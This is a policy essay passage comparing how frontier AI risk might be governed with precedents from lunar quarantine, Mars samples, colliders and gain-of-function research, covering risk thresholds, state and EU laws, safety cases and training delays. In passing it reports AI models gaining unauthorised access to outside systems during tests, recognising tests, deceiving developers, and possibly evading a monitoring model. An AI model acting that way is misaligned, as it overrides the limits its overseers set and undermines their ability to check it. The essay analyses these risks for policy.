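Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise claims about AI, reject this kind of calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past events are similar enough to AI catastrophe. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they use known physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact, but AI has no such theory. The third is judgement, which they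 regard as a guess expressed as a number. A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much, because it comes from predicting events that happen fairly often. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.01%, it would take hundreds of comparable events to tell which is right.

Koessler and colleagues, who are more worried about AI, also call existing risk estimates highly unreliable. They contrast AI with American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Aircraft engineers can support such a figure with records of how often parts fail.

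Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat a risk estimate of 5% or 90% like the failure rate of an aircraft part. Their argument applies equally to the claim that the risk is negligible, since that is also a probability estimate. They accept that policy has to deal with the uncertainty, and recommend measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were tiny. Kapoor has also welcomed METR's more open-ended tests, according to Newsroom America.

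The collider reviewers could put an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the probability of catastrophe, based on observations of stars. People who feared the collider could check that figure, though critics could still argue about whether it was low enough. No observation of AI yet supports a comparable bound for the next generation of models. The table compares the evidence in the five cases.

| Evidence | Moon | Mars samples | Colliders | Gain-of-function | Frontier AI |
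|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Physical reasons to expect a sterile surface | Good engineering models of release, none of Martian life | Well-tested physics, weaker for vacuum decay and black holes | Models of how diseases spread, uncertain for new viruses | No tested theory of a model's conduct |
| Natural experiment | None used | Martian meteorites, probably the rocks least likely to carry life | Cosmic rays striking planets and stars | Natural pandemics, which show the harm but not the chance of an accident | Earlier models and human institutions, both poor matches |
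| Direct tests | Exposure of animals and plants to lunar material | Tests of capsules now, of samples after return | Early collisions, after the machine had started | Ferret experiments, an imperfect guide to humans | Trials with novices and tests of models, which may recognise them |
| Precursors | Leaks in containment, but no lunar organism | None, since no samples have returned | None | Laboratory infections, some fatal | Unauthorised access to real computer systems |
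| Probability | One in a hundred million or a billion, with no data behind it | A limit of one in a million on release | For strangelets at RHIC, bounds from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ | From 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.1% per laboratory-year | Estimates from 0.38% to over 90%, for differently defined events |

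## Which features of the earlier rules fit frontier AI

A regulator can take precautions without knowing the probability of a disaster, as NASA did with its lunar quarantine and ESA with its limit on releases from Mars samples. Some features of the older rules might therefore work for AI, even though nobody can calculate a credible bound on its risks.

### A limit fixed in advance

ESA's one-in-a-million limit gave the engineers planning to return Mars samples a clear target, although no mission has yet had to meet it. AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted such a policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed.

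A capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the company is accepting. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving it from a risk threshold, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, treats an annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI company or regulator would choose a limit like this, model how AI could lead to the harm, and work back to the level of capability at which the risk would exceed it.

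Suppose a model may add no more than one in 10,000 to the annual chance of a mass-casualty attack. As before, b is that chance without AI and r is the factor by which the model multiplies it. Let s be the share of the added risk that safeguards remove. The model is within the limit if

(r − 1) × b × (1 − s) ≤ 1/10,000

If b is 1 in 5,000, a model without safeguards reaches the limit at r = 1.5. With safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk, it reaches the limit at r = 6. The company would therefore set its capability threshold at 1.5 and require those safeguards for any model between 1.5 and 6.

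But nobody knows b. If it were 1 in 50,000, the same limit would allow r = 6 with no safeguards. Measuring r is also hard. The laboratory trial with novices was too small to show whether r was above or below 1.5 for its models.

A fixed risk limit would make it harder for a company to decide, once it has a model to sell, that the risk is acceptable after all. But it would also reward whoever produced the lowest risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

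The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which most of the large Western developers signed in 2025, is close to this advice. Signatories define tiers of risk by capability, may add risk estimates, and must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds. The company still chooses the limit in both cases. California can fine a company for breaking its framework, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

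### An outside body able to delay

The committee that oversaw the lunar quarantine could have delayed Apollo 11 using its members' legal powers, but chose not to. The European Commission is the closest counterpart in AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale in the EU.

The Commission may soon use those powers. It is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' intrusions into other organisations' systems, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

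The AI Act is hard to apply to the intrusions because it exempts research, and they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the intrusions could still count as a failure to assess risk, but lawyers dispute whether the Act extends that far, as Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Even if it does, a power over sales applies most clearly once a model is ready to sell, and by then the company may have been using it for months.

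American officials have less power to delay a model. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027.

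| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine | Approval needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but the Commission can restrict sales |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No |
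| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

New York counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates have revenue above $500 million a year. For such a company, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal law that goes further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside companies with roughly the access of an employee. The law would also let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

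Anthropic has already let evaluators in voluntarily, but the political scientist David Karpf doubts that this achieves much. Amodei had compared such monitoring to bank supervision. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. The lunar committee's history supports Karpf. NASA listened to the committee largely because the Public Health Service could turn the astronauts away.

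### The burden of proof on the operator

A Mars sample must stay contained until scientists show that it is safe or sterilise it. This rule is untested because no mission has yet returned a Mars sample. In the collider cases, the burden of proof fell on the critics, and none of them met it.

The AI counterpart is the safety case. Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a developer should submit one before a large training run, covering the model's expected abilities, the security around it and the plan for testing it. Such runs might eventually need regulators' approval, as rocket launches do.

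*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out the main ways a developer can argue that a model is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, or it can be trusted not to try. The argument from inability weakens as models improve. The incidents of 2026 count against relying on safeguards alone, and it is hard to show that a model is trustworthy if it recognises when it is being tested.

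That is why some people who want AI development to slow down oppose making it depend on safety cases. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an article for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. If the rule worked as written, development would stop once models became that capable. Westover instead expects commercial pressure to lead auditors to approve weak arguments, and companies to carry on "with a stamp of approval". The lax certification of NASA's lunar laboratory is a precedent for this kind of approval.

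Westover also objects that a safety case for releasing a model leaves out other dangers, such as theft of the methods used to build it. A broader case could include security, and Belfield's does. It is harder to answer the objection that nobody has agreed what a good case looks like. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision, because regulators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. The drawback, as with the American policy on gain-of-function research, is that vague rules may deter useful projects. Schuett and colleagues assume that large AI companies can cope with the uncertainty, which is plausible for companies with big legal departments but less so for small ones.

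### Containment with an ending condition

NASA released each quarantined lunar crew after three weeks of good health and clean tests, a condition it had set beforehand. An AI company can similarly keep a new model inside its own network until it passes certain tests.

Anthropic has recently adopted several delays, most of which end on a set date. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A date is easy to check, but its arrival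 doesn't show that the model is safe. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models is closer to the lunar rule, because it is meant to last until the company's filters against misuse improve.

A company could state in advance what test result it would require, such as no unauthorised access to outside systems in a set number of trials. By the rule of three, it would need 300 trials without such access to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, and more if the model recognised some of them as tests. Running 300 trials is affordable, but a rate just below 1% would be far too high for a model with millions of users.

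Delay also hurts AI companies more than it hurt NASA. A Moon rock loses no scientific value during a month in containment, but a frontier model may lose much of its commercial value in a few months as competitors overtake it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't contain the model again, since anyone may have a copy.

### Reach by treaty, law or funding

The Outer Space Treaty leaves enforcement to governments, and American rules on gain-of-function research work mainly through conditions on federal grants. The leading AI companies don't need research grants, so grant conditions would do little to regulate them.

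Belfield instead proposes controlling access to chips. In 2024 he thought regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, because training a frontier model needs enormous data centres full of specialised chips. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government could let companies buy chips in bulk only if they accepted oversight, and countries could refuse to export chips to states without similar rules.

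The plan depends on frontier models continuing to need so much computing power, as Belfield acknowledges. New York's law has the same weakness. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need a tenth of that in just over three years. A law with a fixed threshold would then miss new models as capable as the ones it was written for.

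Ordinary law can reach foreign companies through their customers. The EU's rules apply to any provider that sells there, wherever it trained its model. State laws have a similar effect in the United States, unless Congress overrides them. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states have prepared for a federal law by letting companies meet some duties through equivalent federal standards. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

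No treaty restricts the training of frontier models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed one led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of training and ban some research, with inspections because neither side would trust the other. The two governments have begun with something much more modest. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed.

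### Resistance to deadlines and races

Pressure to meet President Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline led the lunar committee to let the first crew fly without the filter. AI companies have no such deadline, but they face pressure from competitors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

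Company policies already take competitors into account. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards were adequate. *Time* reported that Anthropic's leaders saw little point in stopping alone while competitors went ahead.

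This makes Anthropic's later six-week delay more notable. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

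Both could be right, because Amodei compared the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while the forecasters estimated the delay's effect on AI progress. On METR's trend, stopping all progress for six weeks would leave the tasks that models can complete about 23% shorter than otherwise. A delay of two or three days would leave them only 1–2% shorter. Anthropic postponed one stage of training for one model, while its other research continued.

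The forecasters expect more from restrictions on research. They estimate that a 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research, if kept up as progress accelerated, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as a starting point for legislation, would delay it by about two months. According to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), letting companies use only 15% of their computing power to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

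All these figures come from people who want AI development to slow down, and they depend on disputed assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own improvement. Comparing the figures is more useful than relying on any one of them, and the comparison suggests that restricting research would do more than postponing a single training run.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic was simply between training runs. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check. Audited disclosures would answer the commenter's question and let competitors see whether a company was keeping an agreement to slow down.

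### Whether to act before a disaster

The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Governments may impose useless or harmful measures if they act early, or be unprepared for harm if they wait. The latest edition, from 2026, still treats this as a central problem for policymakers.

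California's governor, Gavin Newsom, leaned towards waiting when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. One of his objections was that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against requiring too much evidence before regulating AI in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The companies with the most information about AI risks have a commercial reason not to look for bad news or publish it. The tobacco industry spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking was harmful. If governments wait for evidence that only companies can produce, it may never come. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to produce evidence, and list 15 aims for them, including model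 registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues reached a similar position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They are more sympathetic to the idea that policy should follow evidence, but think policy should also help produce evidence faster. They recommend testing before release, more disclosure by companies, legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws, and monitoring of harms after release. One of the colleagues, Arvind Narayanan, thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. People who disagree about the size of the risk can therefore still agree on rules for investigating it.

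In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience to prevention. They would strengthen the institutions and defences that limit harm, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers do. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies because this would concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of those companies failed.

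Narayanan and Kapoor's approach of relying on resilience has an advantage for unobserved hazards, since better vaccines and more secure computers are useful however likely an AI catastrophe is. It works less well for a catastrophe that leaves no chance to recover. They think such a catastrophe is unlikely, partly because they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give people time to adapt. If that prediction is wrong, the case for relying on resilience is much weaker.

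The state laws mostly follow the advice to gather evidence, but they may miss the most useful kind, which comes from incidents in which nobody was hurt. Aviation regulators, for example, learn from near-collisions. According to Bot Mutiny, New York's definition of a critical safety incident covers losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury. The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not meet that condition. California also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not if they occur in a test designed to provoke deception.

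New York also exempts the reports from its public records law. This may encourage companies to be frank, and it withholds some details that would help attackers. But it rules out the kind of outside scrutiny that improved the collider reviews. A public version without the sensitive details would allow some of that scrutiny.

### How close the comparison is

Only a few laboratories could have built a collider powerful enough to raise safety concerns, and they answered to governments. AI companies are private, and their number may grow as training gets cheaper. Belfield puts the number at five to ten, so this is probably a smaller problem for now than it sounds. The larger difference is that millions of people can use a released model in ways its developer never tested.

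A single approval before release would also cover much less for frontier AI than it did for a collider. Brookhaven's reviewers assessed a machine that would run for years at known energies, whereas AI companies keep releasing new models and changing how people use the old ones. On METR's trend, a reviewed model's successors could handle tasks twice as long within four months.

AI also offers much larger benefits than Moon rocks or strangelets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delay costs lives, and an expected-loss calculation has to include them. Suppose AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. Delaying that by a year would cost six million lives. With eight billion people at risk, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered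 the chance of extinction by more than

6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075%

Someone who puts the risk at 5% might easily believe that a year of safety research would cut it by 0.075 percentage points, but someone who puts it below 0.075% could not, because the whole risk would be smaller than that. So the benefits of AI don't rule out delay, but they make the decision depend on probabilities that nobody can agree on. RHIC's reviewers never faced this problem, because postponing the collider would have caused very few deaths, if any.

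None of the older hazards could act strategically, as a model may when it recognises a test. Financial audits are a closer precedent here. Auditors expect some of the people they check to hide things, so they arrive unannounced and compare records from different sources.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that gain-of-function research shares most of these traits. Many laboratories around the world, some privately funded, can do the experiments and repeat them, and supporters expect medical benefits. A virus can spread far beyond the laboratory that made it, and anyone with the right skills can copy a published method. Someone who misuses a pathogen can also plan, even though the pathogen itself can't.

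Gain-of-function research offers a precedent for most of AI's difficulties. But it has the least settled rules of the three older fields, and it still has no definition that both sides accept.

### One training run under three procedures

Suppose a company wants to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one, then use it internally for three months before release.

On a committee like the one for Apollo, the company would have six of the eleven seats and public agencies most of the rest. The agencies would probably ask how the company would secure the weights and when its staff could start using the model. The company would have to consult them before changing the plan. But if they thought the training run was unsafe, they could do little about it, because no American agency has a clear power to stop a run on the grounds that its safety case is weak. If a competitor was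 about to release its own model, the members would also be under the same sort of pressure as the lunar committee.

A rule like ESA's would limit the chance that the model gained unauthorised access to an outside system at any time in the three months to one in a million. The rate in Anthropic's records, one such incident per 120 million transcripts, looks well within the limit. But if the new model produced 480 million transcripts at the same rate, the company should expect four incidents, and the chance of at least one would be

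1 − e⁻⁴ ≈ 98%

To meet the limit for the whole period, the rate per transcript would have to be about four million times lower. The company could add barriers, such as a tighter test environment and a second model to monitor the first. It would then have to show that the barriers don't fail together, but a model able to break out of the test environment might also be able to deceive the monitor. Engineers can crash-test a Mars capsule before launch, but this company could test its barriers against the new model only after training it.

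If a frontier AI model were reviewed the way the colliders were, the reviewers, most of them the company's own researchers, would have neither a tested theory of the model's behaviour nor a good natural experiment. They could estimate the new model's capabilities by extrapolating from earlier models, but that would not give them an upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe. Honesty would require them to admit this gap, as the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition did in 1946, though only after the first bomb had been detonated.
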